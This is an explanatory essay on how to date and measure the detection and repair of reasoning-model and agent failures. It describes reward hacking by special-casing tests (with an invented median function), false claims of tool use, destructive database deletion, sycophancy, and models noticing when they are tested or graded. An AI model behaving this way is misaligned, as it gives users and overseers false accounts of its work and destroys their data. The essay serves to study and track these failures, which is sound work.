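# How long failures of reasoning models and AI agents take to be found and fixed

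## The three failures and the training behind them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. An AI agent is a model that acts over many steps through tools such as a command line, a browser or a database. Both came into wide use after late 2024, and they brought failures that users of earlier chatbots seldom saw. Models wrote code that passed its tests but was otherwise useless. They reported running programs they had never run. Agents deleted data that users had told them to leave alone. Dated public documents can show, at least in part, how long people took to notice these failures and developers then took to fix them. Reading those documents requires some knowledge of how the systems work and of the ordinary mistakes that look like these failures.

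### Reasoning models and agents

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, uses a riddle to show what the chain of thought adds. The riddle describes something that is dark as night in the morning light, lives up high until somebody grinds it, and sits dry until it drowns. A system without reasoning immediately answered "sugar cube" and defended it fluently. A reasoning system considered pencils, coffee beans and candles, compared how well each fitted, and chose the coffee bean. Developers train models to work this way largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* lists reinforcement learning as the training method for the company's whole o series. Developers usually hide all or part of the chain of thought from users.

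Developers build an agent by surrounding a model with software, called scaffolding, that connects it to its tools. The model writes a command, the scaffolding executes it and adds the output to the text the model is working from, and the model writes the next command. This can go on for hundreds of rounds with nobody watching. A chatbot's bad advice does no harm until somebody follows it, but an agent may have carried out its own bad idea before anyone reads about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates the risks of agents higher because people have less chance to step in before a failure does damage.

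### Training on tasks that a program can check

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the training of reasoning models to three ideas: generate many attempts at a task, evaluate them with an outside signal, and make the successful ones more likely. The signal comes from a verifier, which for a maths problem can be a program that compares the final answer with the known one, and for a coding problem can be a program that runs tests. Where no such program is possible, as with general helpfulness, developers train a second model on human preferences to do the scoring. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this training, recommends using a program wherever the task allows it. A program gives the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and can't be swayed by flattery.

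The Chinese developer DeepSeek published an unusually full account of the method in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The company trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by rewarding correct final answers and adherence to minor formatting requirements, but did not constrain the content of the reasoning. For code, a compiler ran each answer against a fixed set of test cases. During training, the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

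The arithmetic inside each training step matters for what follows. For every question the researchers drew a group of 16 answers, gave each answer a reward *r*, and computed its advantage *A* over the rest of the group:

*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and answers with a negative *A* less likely. (A further term discourages large departures from an earlier version of the model.) On a coding task that is too hard for the model, 14 of the 16 attempts might try a general method, fail the tests and get a reward of 0, while the other two return the values that the tests expect and get 1. The mean is then 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so each hard-coded answer has an advantage of about +2.65 and each honest failure about −0.38, which pushes the model strongly towards hard-coding.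 On an easy task where all 16 attempts pass, every reward equals the mean, so the rewards don't push the model either way. The pressure to cheat is therefore greatest on tasks where honest attempts fail.

### What each failure looks like

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure in a way its designer did not intend. Test special-casing is reward hacking in code. Here is a made-up case, a Python function that should find the median of a list, followed by its two tests:

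```python
def median(values):
    if values == [3, 1, 2]: return 2
    if values == [4, 1, 3, 2]: return 2.5
    return 0

assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5
```

Both tests pass, so a verifier that runs them gives full marks. But the function stores the answers to the two tests instead of computing a median, and it returns 0 for any other list, such as [10, 20, 30]. A program that sorted the list and took the middle value would earn the same reward. Another version of the trick leaves the function broken and edits the tests so that they pass.

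Fabricated tool use means claiming to have run code, searched or checked something without having done so. Suppose a user asks for the 10,000th prime number in a session with no code tool, and the model replies that it ran a short script that printed 104,729. The number is correct, but the model could not have run a script. Transluce, an outside auditor, recorded such claims when it tested OpenAI's o3 model.

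An agent takes a destructive action when it deletes or overwrites data or work that it had no permission to remove. For example, an agent might be told to add a column to a customer table and keep all existing records. The change fails because some old records break a new rule, so the agent drops the database, rebuilds it empty and runs the change again. This adds the column without an error, but the customer records are lost. In the best-known real case, Replit's coding agent deleted a user's live database in July 2025.

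### How far the training explains them

The usual explanation starts with the gap between what people want and what a grader can check. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes most training measures as proxies. Passing tests stands in for working code, and user ratings stand in for helpful conversation. If a shortcut scores well during training, training reinforces it, which Rogero calls almost tautological. On this view the three failures have the same cause, because hard-coding a value, reporting a check that never happened and forcing a way past an obstacle are all easy ways to score well.

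The explanation fits special-casing best, because there the tests are the reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents verifiable rewards as free of the errors of a learned reward model, with one remaining weakness, which is that a solution can pass the check without being correct. This is a large weakness because it is hard to write tests that only a correct program can pass. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reported special-casing and attributed it to reward hacking in training.

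Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can score highly by doing something its users would not want. They compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further, including with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model exploited the settings more often in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. The average rise was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which is roughly what one would expect if the exploitation comes from training on code with tests.

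Part of the rise in cheating may reflect greater competence, because the models without the extra training often could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat at all. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also had no access to the training runs of the frontier models they tested, so they could not tell how much of the behaviour came from exploits that had earned reward in training and how much from the general style of reasoning that such training produces. Reward hacking does not require reinforcement learning, either. Rogero cites image models trained on labelled chest scans to detect pneumonia. These models learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and they did much worse on scans from other hospitals.

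The explanation is plausible for fabricated tool use, but the evidence is more indirect. In one of the eight settings, a model had to complete several small tasks, and the file for one of them was empty. According to the prompt, a script would check only that every task had an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found that the article it had to summarise was missing, read the scoring script, and invented a summary, which passed. Such fabricated work is similar to a false claim about using a tool. A verifier that reads only the final answer will give the same score whether or not the model did the checking it describes. A learned reward model might even give a higher score to an answer that mentions a check. Guo and colleagues found learned reward models easier to exploit as training went on, and they used preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps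 in the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1.

None of this directly shows a false tool claim earning reward. A simpler possible explanation is that models learn to make such claims without any reward, by imitating training text in which programmers often write that they ran something and got a certain result.

Rewarding finished tasks in training explains destructive actions less well than it explains the other two failures. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager, and remove something that stands in the way of a goal it has understood correctly. It may make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy. It may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page. Or it may pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice.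 Only overeagerness looks much like the result of rewarding finished tasks, where the grader checks that the task is done and ignores what else has changed. Anthropic attributed the examples it gave from its internal incident log to overeagerness, but in one of them, the deletion of shared code branches, a misread instruction was also partly to blame.

Two more causes have little to do with reward. In a long session, an early warning ("don't touch the live data") can drop out of the text the model is working from, or influence the model less than the latest error message does. The agent may also have permissions it never needed, which explain why a delete command works but not why the agent issues it. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its task requires, first among ten principles for managing the risks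 of agents.

### Border cases

An honest partial solution can look like special-casing because both work on some inputs and fail on others. A median function that handles odd-length lists and raises an error for the rest is incomplete, but it works on odd-length lists that nobody has tested, and the error makes the gap visible. Changing the numbers in the tests usually separates the two, since the partial solution still passes on odd-length lists and the special-cased one fails. A code comment disclosing the special-casing makes it easier to spot but doesn't make the function any more useful.

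In their coding settings, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues instead altered one test in each problem so that it expected a wrong answer. A program that solves the problem as described fails that test, so a perfect score indicates an exploit. They concede that some of their settings may be ambiguous about which behaviour is correct, in which case a perfect score would be weaker evidence of one.

Fabricated tool use is easy to confuse with factual error, and much writing on AI calls both "hallucination". A factual error is a false statement about the world and can be checked against a reference work, while fabricated tool use is a false statement about what the model did and can be checked against the log of its tool calls. The prime number example contains a correct fact and a fabricated action. The reverse happens when a model runs a program but misreads the output. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI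 reported hallucination rates on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, and on PersonQA, which covers public facts about people. Both test factual accuracy, so a model could get perfect scores and still regularly invent tool calls.

Invented references fall between false facts and fabricated tool use. Anthropic published an example in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked for a scientific paper on sugar, supplied more than 20 citations, many of them to works that do not exist. The invented citations are false facts, but they would have been fabricated tool use if the model had said it found them in a database search.

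Whether a destructive action counts as a failure depends on what the user approved, and users are often vague. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of some code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another example, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. Both users had approved some kind of deletion, but approval has to cover the particular thing the agent removes. If the wording leaves that unclear, an irreversible deletion is hard to defend as approved. If a user clearly orders the removal of a database and regrets it an hour later, the agent has not failed.

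An action's severity is separate from whether the agent had permission to take it. An agent can lack permission to overwrite a scratch file, which scores 0 on the 0-to-10 harm scale in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, or to delete rows from a production database, which scores 7.

### Release documents

Developers record many of these failures in a system card or model card, a document released with a new model. It describes the model's tests and known faults, and often gives some account of its training. Anthropic says it documents test results to be transparent and to improve its own safety processes. Customers who build on a model also need to know what to guard against, and the card can include advice on that.

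Developers still decide most of what goes into their release documents. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI risk management remains largely voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make parts of it law, and developers have commercial reasons to withhold important information. A release document is therefore good evidence that the developer knew about the faults it describes by the time it was published, but much weaker evidence that there were no others.

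## Which dates to record and how to compute the lags

A system card gives only one of the dates needed to calculate how long people took to notice a fault and how long the developer then took to fix it. Most of the others have to come from documents written for other purposes.

Security researchers have had this problem for longer, and their practice is worth borrowing. They normally report a software flaw to the vendor in private and set a deadline for fixing it. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the vendor 90 days to release a patch, and the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch. If a vendor patches on day 47, the details come out on day 77. Each flaw ends up with dates for the report, patch and publication, so anyone can compute the lags. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, computed the time from report to released fix for a sample of 1,417 advisories from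 another programme, the Zero Day Initiative, which allows vendors 120 days. The median was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, close enough to the limit to suggest that the deadline itself has some effect.

AI failures rarely come with a deadline or a dated report. Users may post about a failure without telling the developer, and developers may know about one for months without disclosing it. The table for AI failures therefore needs more columns, some of which will stay empty.

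### Six dates

| Symbol | Date | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| *R* | Release of the first affected model | The day users could first get the earliest model known to show the failure. For a single incident, the day of the act |
| *K* | Developer's first knowledge | The first dated sign that somebody at the developer had recognised the failure |
| *P* | First public record | The date of the earliest public document that describes the failure recognisably |
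| *A* | Developer's acknowledgement | The developer's first public statement that the failure is real |
| *F* | First shipped fix | The day a change meant to stop or limit the failure reached users |
| *V* | First independent check | The day somebody outside the developer published a test of the fix |

*K* is the hardest date to find, because it usually comes from the developer's own account, written afterwards. It can also be hard to define. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their angry or impulsive ideas. OpenAI rolled out the update on April 24 and 25, 2025, and the problem was clear by April 27. Some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone and style, and nobody had flagged sycophancy. *K* is therefore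 best set at April 27, with a note about the testers. If vague unease counted, developers would have "known" about nearly every failure in advance. However, the stricter rule favours developers whose staff don't write their suspicions down.

Project Zero has begun to publish the equivalent date for software. Under a trial that Willis (2025) announced, the team publishes the vendor's name, the product and the date of the report within about a week of reporting a flaw. A similar notice for AI failures would establish *K* whenever the developer learned of the failure from an outsider.

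*F* needs care too, because developers often announce a fix before users have it. Schoen (2022), also of Project Zero, measured how long three open-source browser projects took to publish patches for flaws the team had reported, and how long they then took to release them. Chrome's developers published a patch after 5.3 days on average and released it 24.6 days later. For WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari, the figures were 11.6 and 61.1 days. Willis counts a flaw as fixed only once the user has installed the update. Users get a fix almost as soon as it is released if the model runs on the developer's servers, but later if they have to install it on their own machines, as with some agents. For those agents, the record should give the number of the version that contains the fix.

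### Five differences

The lags follow by subtraction, in days:

- Detection lag = the earlier of *K* and *P*, minus *R*
- Disclosure lag = *A* − *K*
- Remediation lag = *F* − *P*
- Verification lag = *V* − *F*
- Total exposure = *F* − *R*

In this invented example, a company sells a coding agent that runs on a model called Larch 2, released on March 3, 2025. The agent sometimes claims to have run tests that it never ran. On March 24 an engineer at the company files an internal ticket about it. On May 12 a user posts session logs that contain the claims but no matching tool calls, and on May 19 the company confirms the problem. On June 16 it ships an update that compares each claim with the log and flags any mismatch. An outside auditor publishes a test of the update on September 15.

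A different question comes up when the auditor also tests Larch 1, the first model of the line, released on September 9, 2024, and finds the same false claims. The last column of the table below gives the answer.

| Quantity | Calculation | Starting from Larch 2 | Starting from Larch 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | March 24 − *R* | 21 days | 196 days |
| Disclosure lag | May 19 − March 24 | 56 days | 56 days |
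| Remediation lag | June 16 − May 12 | 35 days | 35 days |
| Verification lag | September 15 − June 16 | 91 days | 91 days |
| Total exposure | June 16 − *R* | 105 days | 280 days |

The first three lags for Larch 2 add up to 112 days, not 105, because they overlap. The company stayed silent for a week after the user's post, and that week counts towards both disclosure and remediation. The remediation lag of 35 days makes the company look faster than it was, since it had known about the fault for 84 days when it shipped the update. Remediation lag starts from *P* because *P* is nearly always available and *K* often isn't. Where *K* is available, it makes sense to give the lag from both dates. If a developer fixes a fault before anyone writes about it publicly, the remediation lag is negative, and the record should show it as "fixed before disclosure".

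In one line, the case reads:

*Larch 2 (invented), false claims of test runs. R March 3, 2025; K March 24; P May 12; A May 19; F June 16 (product fix); V September 15. Detection 21 days, disclosure 56, remediation 35, verification 91, exposure 105.*

### The model or its line

Moving the start to Larch 1 adds 175 days to both the detection lag and total exposure, and does not change the other three. Once the auditor has shown that Larch 1 made the same false claims, 280 days is the better figure for exposure, because customers of the line could encounter the failure throughout that time. The 105-day figure is still how long the failure lasted in Larch 2.

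If nobody had tested Larch 1, the exposure would lie between 105 and 280 days. The rule is to count from the first model *known* to show the failure and to give the date of the line's first model as an outer limit. Restarting the count with every release would be worse, because a developer that replaced its model every two months could then never show an exposure much longer than two months, even if the failure never went away.

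When a product change made after a model's release causes a failure, exposure should be counted from the date of the change. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced complaints about its coding agent in spring 2026 to three product changes. The first, on March 4, lowered the amount of reasoning the agent did by default. It affected Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, but the exposure starts on March 4. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7, after 34 days.

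### Four kinds of fix

"Fixed" can mean at least four things, and they arrive at very different speeds.

A prompt change alters the standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's text, and it can go out within hours. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions late on the same Sunday that the sycophancy had become clear. With GPT-5.4, it moved the rules on when an agent must ask for confirmation into such instructions, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the ability to update them rapidly as one reason. But a prompt change only makes the failure less likely, and only where the prompt applies. Customers who build on the model with their own instructions may not get it. A prompt change can also do harm. The third of Anthropic's changes told the model to keep its final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. A later test of individual prompt lines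 found a 3% drop in performance on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after shipping it.

A product fix changes the software around the model, such as its permissions or backups. It limits the damage but doesn't change the model's tendencies. An agent with good backups is just as likely to delete a database, but the user gets the data back. Such fixes can ship in days or weeks. Anthropic's second change contained a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in resumed sessions. The company repaired it after 15 days, more than a week of which went to finding and confirming the cause. Going back to an earlier model is a borderline case, but it counts as a product fix here because it involves no new training. It is possible only while an older, better-behaved version exists. OpenAI's return to the older GPT-4o took about 24 hours.

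Repairing the training environment means correcting the tests or rewards that taught the model the failure. This helps only models that the developer trains afterwards, not those already in use, so it should not count as *F* on its own.

Retraining produces a new model with less of the failure. In the case records, the term "model fix" covers both retraining and the repair. The date of retraining is the day the retrained model reaches users. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI trained agents to undo their own changes after long sessions while leaving simulated user work alone. Retraining is the slowest of the four, and the only one that changes the model's tendency wherever people use it.

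One harmless fault received most of these kinds of fix. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, which OpenAI didn't find alarming. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation traced it to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of their goblins. OpenAI retired it in mid-March 2026 (a product fix), removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of the training data (a repair of the training environment). GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it had the habit too. OpenAI added an instruction against it in Codex, its coding agent (a prompt change). OpenAI's account of April 29 named no released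 model trained after the repair. A table with a single "fixed" column would give mid-March and omit the training repair and the prompt change.

### Missing and uncertain dates

When a developer describes a failure in a new model's system card, *R*, *P* and *A* all fall on the same day, so the public lag is zero days. Inside the company, however, *K* falls on an unknown date before the release, so the formula for the detection lag would give a negative number of unknown size. The entry should read "public: 0 days; developer: before release, date unknown", and the disclosure lag is also unknown. Occasionally a card gives a little more information about the date. OpenAI's card for o3 summarises 15 days of testing by METR, a research nonprofit, which detected reward hacking in earlier versions of the model. The failure was therefore seen before the release, though the card doesn't give the day.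 A public lag of zero means that users could learn of the failure at release, but also that the developer shipped a model with a known fault, and the remediation lag is counted from that day.

Other dates are known only as ranges. Suppose the company behind Larch 2 had said only that it learned of the false claims "in March", after the release. *K* would then lie between March 3 and March 31, the detection lag between 0 and 28 days, and the disclosure lag between 49 and 77 days. The two lags always add up to 77 days, so the longest value of one can't be combined with the longest value of the other. For OpenAI's goblins, the start date is uncertain because the company first clearly saw the pattern after GPT-5.1 but said it may have begun earlier. Counting from the release of GPT-5.1 therefore gives a minimum for the exposure.

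Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that public registers of AI incidents typically record an incident under the date of the report, which can be days or months after the event. For 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles, the mean delay was 170 days. A register's date is therefore only the latest possible date of the incident, and the actual date has to come from the underlying reports.

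Overlapping faults also make it hard to tell which fault a complaint is about. Anthropic started looking into complaints in early March 2026 and at first had trouble distinguishing them from the usual variation in user feedback. A complaint from early March can't be about the March 26 bug, but one from April 1 could be about that bug, the lower reasoning setting or both. Each fault should have its own row, and a complaint should count as the first public record of a fault only if it recognisably describes that fault's symptom.

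If no fix has shipped, the remediation lag has only a lower bound. If the Larch company had still done nothing by December 31, 2025, the entry would be "at least 233 days, open on December 31, 2025". Leaving such cases out makes developers look faster than they are. Schoen's figures for 2019 to 2021 show how to report them. Project Zero had reported 376 flaws, of which vendors had fixed 351, declined to fix 14 and left 11 open. His average of 61 days covers only fixed flaws, but his other counts show that it leaves out fewer than one in ten. An average can leave out far more. By November 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues, software maintainers had fixed 165 (5%) of the 3,216 reports that Anthropic had sent them directly. Readers could learn almost nothing about what usually happens to a report from an average over those 165. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) has a similar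 gap, and its author concedes that its measures of repair speed cover only flaws that vendors had fixed and disclosed.

A failure that comes back gets a second spell under the same entry. Suppose the false claims reappear in a Larch 3 released on October 6, 2025, and the company ships another fix on October 27. Total exposure is then 105 + 21 = 126 days, spread over 238 days of calendar time. Treating the return as a new failure would give two quick repairs and hide the relapse. But if the auditor's test in September had found the false claims still there, the first spell would have continued past June 16. Incomplete fixes are common enough in software to take seriously. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% did not fully remove the flaw. Total exposure is therefore provisional until someone independently checks the fix. How far the failure rate should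 fall to pass that check is a separate question of measurement.

### Ranges instead of averages

A single long lag can make the mean misleading. Anthropic's three product faults lasted 34, 15 and 4 days, a mean of about 18. Adding the invented Larch case, at 280 days, raises the mean to about 83, which is not close to any of the four lags.

The cases are few, and they are also not a random sample. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the filters between a harm and a public register. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it, and whoever runs the register has to pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. Sudden, dramatic failures that affect well-resourced English-speaking consumers pass these filters easily. Slow failures that nobody connects with the AI system have long detection lags and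 may never reach the register. The average lag among registered cases will therefore tend to be too short, by an amount that can't be calculated from those cases.

The table's closing date also biases the lags. In a table that closes in October 2026, a failure of a model released that August can have a detection lag of two months at most. Failures of the same model that take longer to find will be missing. Detection would therefore seem to speed up towards the end of any such table even if nothing had changed.

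Schoen, who had a much larger sample, warned that a change in his colleagues' choice of targets could move the figures as much as a change in the vendors' behaviour. For a handful of AI failures, it is safer to give the shortest and longest lags, the number of cases, and how many remain open. The range also depends on which cases are selected, but reporting it implies only that lags of these lengths have occurred.

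### Wrong dates in the documents

Developers sometimes misdate their documents, or revise a document and leave the old date at the top. OpenAI has republished its o3 and o4-mini card as a web page headed "Published March 1, 2024", but it released o3 on April 16, 2025. Using the date in the heading would put OpenAI's disclosure of o3's faults 411 days before the model's release. That date must be wrong, because the text compares o3 with o1 and describes the launch as the first under version 2 of the company's safety framework. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) dates the original PDF to April 2025 in its reference list.

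Revisions are harder to spot. On April 24, 2026, a year after the release, OpenAI added a section on chains of thought to the same page. One sentence in it names GPT-5.2 as the model under test, apparently left over from another card. OpenAI also revised a section of the GPT-5.4 card that day, 50 days after publishing the card on March 5. Both sections carry a notice. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company documents, recorded an update to the page for the GPT-5.5 card one day after the card's date of April 23. Anthropic corrected figures in its Claude 4 card after publication. Even an unrevised card can mislead about older models. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI notes that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the figures at launch, so the original card is needed to establish what users had on release day.

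Researchers should work from archived copies. A capture in a web archive shows that a passage existed by the day of the capture, but not when it first appeared. If an earlier capture of the same page lacks the passage, it was added between the two captures, and the table can give those dates as a range. When the archive has no early capture, a surviving original PDF is better evidence than the web page that replaced it. Researchers should also save their own copy of each document on the day they read it and record that day beside the date printed on the document.

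## Where to look for the first record, and what each source misses

The first public record of a failure may be in a developer's system card, an auditor's report, a user's complaint or a developer's later account of its own monitoring. A searcher has to check all four, but checking them in that order saves work. System cards are few, and a keyword search of them takes minutes. Auditors' reports take longer, but they often describe a failure's outward symptoms precisely enough to help with searching users' complaints, which are too numerous to search without a symptom and a rough date. Developers' accounts of their monitoring tend to come out months after the events, so they seldom contain the first public record, but they are the most likely source for *K*, the date the developer first knew of the failure.

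| Source | What its writers can see | What they tend to miss | Dates it can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release documents | Training runs, unreleased versions, full chains of thought | Failures that appear only in real use | *P* and *A*; rarely *K* |
| Auditors' reports | Complete transcripts of their own test runs | Ordinary use, and most of the hidden reasoning | *P* and *V* |
| Users' reports | Their own sessions and the damage done | Failures that look like success | *P*, and the day of an incident |
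| Developers' monitoring | Large samples of real use | Rare failures, and traffic outside the sample | *K*, usually as a range |

### Release documents

The developer's staff who write a system card have more access than anyone outside the company, but they also decide what to publish. Disclosing a fault isn't always against the company's commercial interest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) opens with the five most important things to know about the new models. The first includes the finding that, in agentic coding tasks, GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did. Customers would probably have discovered this themselves, and the card advises them to supervise the agent's work. A developer has less reason to mention a fault that customers are unlikely to notice.

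Models can often recognise the tests behind a card. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate instance of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. In the tests for reward hacking, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored in 76% of runs, against 0.12% of real conversations. A card's figure for test special-casing could therefore be too low if the model behaves better when it expects a grader, or too high if it treats the test as a puzzle to beat.

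Searching old cards for a failure's symptom is safer than searching for its name, because developers change their categories and one failure can fit several of them. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI merged two categories of disallowed content, renamed another, and warned that its severity levels for misbehaving agents were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. OpenAI's graders also have separate categories for lying about tools, misrepresenting finished work, and claiming to work in the background. A false claim to have run a test suite could fall under either of the first two.

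The date on a card is usually accurate to the day, apart from the errors and silent revisions already described, but it may differ from the day users got the model. OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on June 26, 2026, when only a small group of partners had access. It planned a general release in the following weeks, so the faults were public before most users had the model. *R* is June 26 if the partners count as users, and the record should include which release *R* refers to.

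### Auditors' reports

An auditor can publish findings that a developer would prefer to leave out. Its reputation depends on finding problems, although it also needs developers' goodwill to test models before release. An auditor sees only a narrow range of a model's behavior. METR, the nonprofit that tested o3, watches models work on tasks it has written, mostly in software and AI research, and doesn't see what happens when ordinary users give the same model their own work.

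METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* describes two ways of finding cheating in o3's runs. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks with open-ended scores, METR staff looked for implausibly high scores and read those runs by hand. For instance, a program that appears to finish in almost no time has probably not done the work. Looking for high scores doesn't help with HCAST, a larger set of tasks, because many of those are pass-or-fail and no score can exceed 1. There METR had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read the transcripts, point to any steps that looked like cheating, and estimate how likely the cheating was to be intentional. Both methods raised many false alarms, so people reviewed every run that METR counted.

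Checking scores misses cheating that fails. METR read every o3 run in three families of RE-Bench tasks where high scores had exposed cheating, and found far more cases than the scores had revealed, including many attempts that hadn't worked.

METR also compared the two methods on RE-Bench runs by an older Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). For this comparison it left out the extra reading of low-scoring runs. The confirmed cases divided as follows:

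| | Transcript reader found it | Transcript reader missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Score check found it | 2 | 1 |
| Score check missed it | 2 | unknown |

The score check found three cases and the transcript reader four, with two in common, which makes five different cases. Ecologists have a method for estimating the unknown cell, called capture-recapture. They catch and mark some fish, put them back, and see what share of a second catch carries marks. Here the transcript reader found two of the three cases that the score check had found, which suggests that it catches about two thirds of all cases. If its four cases are two thirds of the total, the total is six:

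*N* = (3 × 4) ÷ 2 = 6

By this estimate, there was one more case that neither method found. METR did not make this calculation, and five cases are too few for a reliable estimate. If the transcript reader had missed one of the two shared cases, the estimated total would have been 9. If it had instead found the one known case it missed, the estimated total would have been 5.

The formula also assumes that the two methods work independently, so that a case found by one is neither more nor less likely to be found by the other. But blatant cheating may be both easier to spot in a transcript and more likely to produce an absurd score. If so, the methods would overlap more than independent ones, and the estimate would be too low. The score check can't detect failed attempts, but the estimate still holds if the transcript reader catches failed and successful attempts equally often. METR did not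 report whether it does.

METR drew a looser conclusion from the same disagreement: it may have significantly undercounted reward hacking. It called its transcript reader crude and thought a much more accurate one was feasible. If an auditor doesn't report cheating by a model, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model didn't cheat. Old transcripts may also be worth rechecking, since a case found in an earlier model can move *R* to an earlier date.

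Some of the undercounting comes from limited access to the chain of thought. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR wrote a classifier for reasoning about reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 queries that METR had previously made to o3. OpenAI then gave METR the 15 highest-scoring chains of thought and 10 drawn at random from the rest. METR confirmed from these 25, less than 1% of the total, that the classifier had picked out real cases, but the 10 random ones were too few to show how many it had missed.

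Auditors also have to decide what counts as a failure. In one programming task, models often wrongly assumed that the answers were stored somewhere they could access and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking but acknowledged that it was unclear whether looking for answers that don't exist is cheating. An auditor using a narrower definition would have left those runs out and might have dated the failure later.

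The publication date of an auditor's report is usually reliable, but the model version behind each result needs checking. METR calculated its percentages for o3 from a version it tested before release, but took its published examples from the released model. Only the examples directly show what users could have encountered.

### Users' reports and incident registers

Users see consequences that nobody else sees. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a ChatGPT user who asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking for confirmation or making a backup. The wrong assumption became apparent only when the user ran the macro and complained of losing all their data. Someone reading the conversation up to that point would have struggled to spot the fault.

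Users see only their own sessions, usually without the full chain of thought, and often have to guess at the cause of a failure. They may also be slow to notice failures that look like success. Code that returns the expected test values seems fine until it runs on other data, perhaps weeks later, and users may never discover that a model falsely claimed to have checked something. Destructive actions are easier to notice because the missing data is hard to overlook. Users have no product to protect, but dramatic stories attract attention, and people who work around a fault may never report it. The number of complaints is therefore a poor guide to how common a failure is.

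Bug trackers are the best place to start. An entry often gives the version number and the steps that led to the failure, and a reply from the developer's staff can establish *A* or put an upper limit on *K*. Forum threads can contain more detail, though the symptom may be buried among unrelated complaints. Social media posts often appear sooner but tend to omit the context, and their authors can delete them. Platforms normally timestamp all three. The timestamp is strong evidence of when somebody posted, but not of when the failure happened. A screenshot copied from elsewhere can be older than the post, and its clock may be in another time zone. Users rarely write "fabricated tool use", so it is better to search for phrases they would use, such as "said it ran the tests" or "deleted my files".

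Most of these failures never reach incident registers. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a large register, which entered its first phase in 2023 according to the OECD's *AI Incidents*. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says the entries come from news articles. A commercial service groups articles about the same event, and language models decide whether the event is an incident, a hazard or neither, write the summary, and look for similar entries. The OECD does not independently verify the press reports. In one place it says the monitor finds around 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another it gives an average of 30.

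An event counts as an incident only if it actually harms health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. A deleted customer database qualifies, but a special-cased function that a programmer notices and throws away does not, and it is unlikely to make the news anyway. Registers of this kind are therefore much more useful for destructive actions than for the other two failures.

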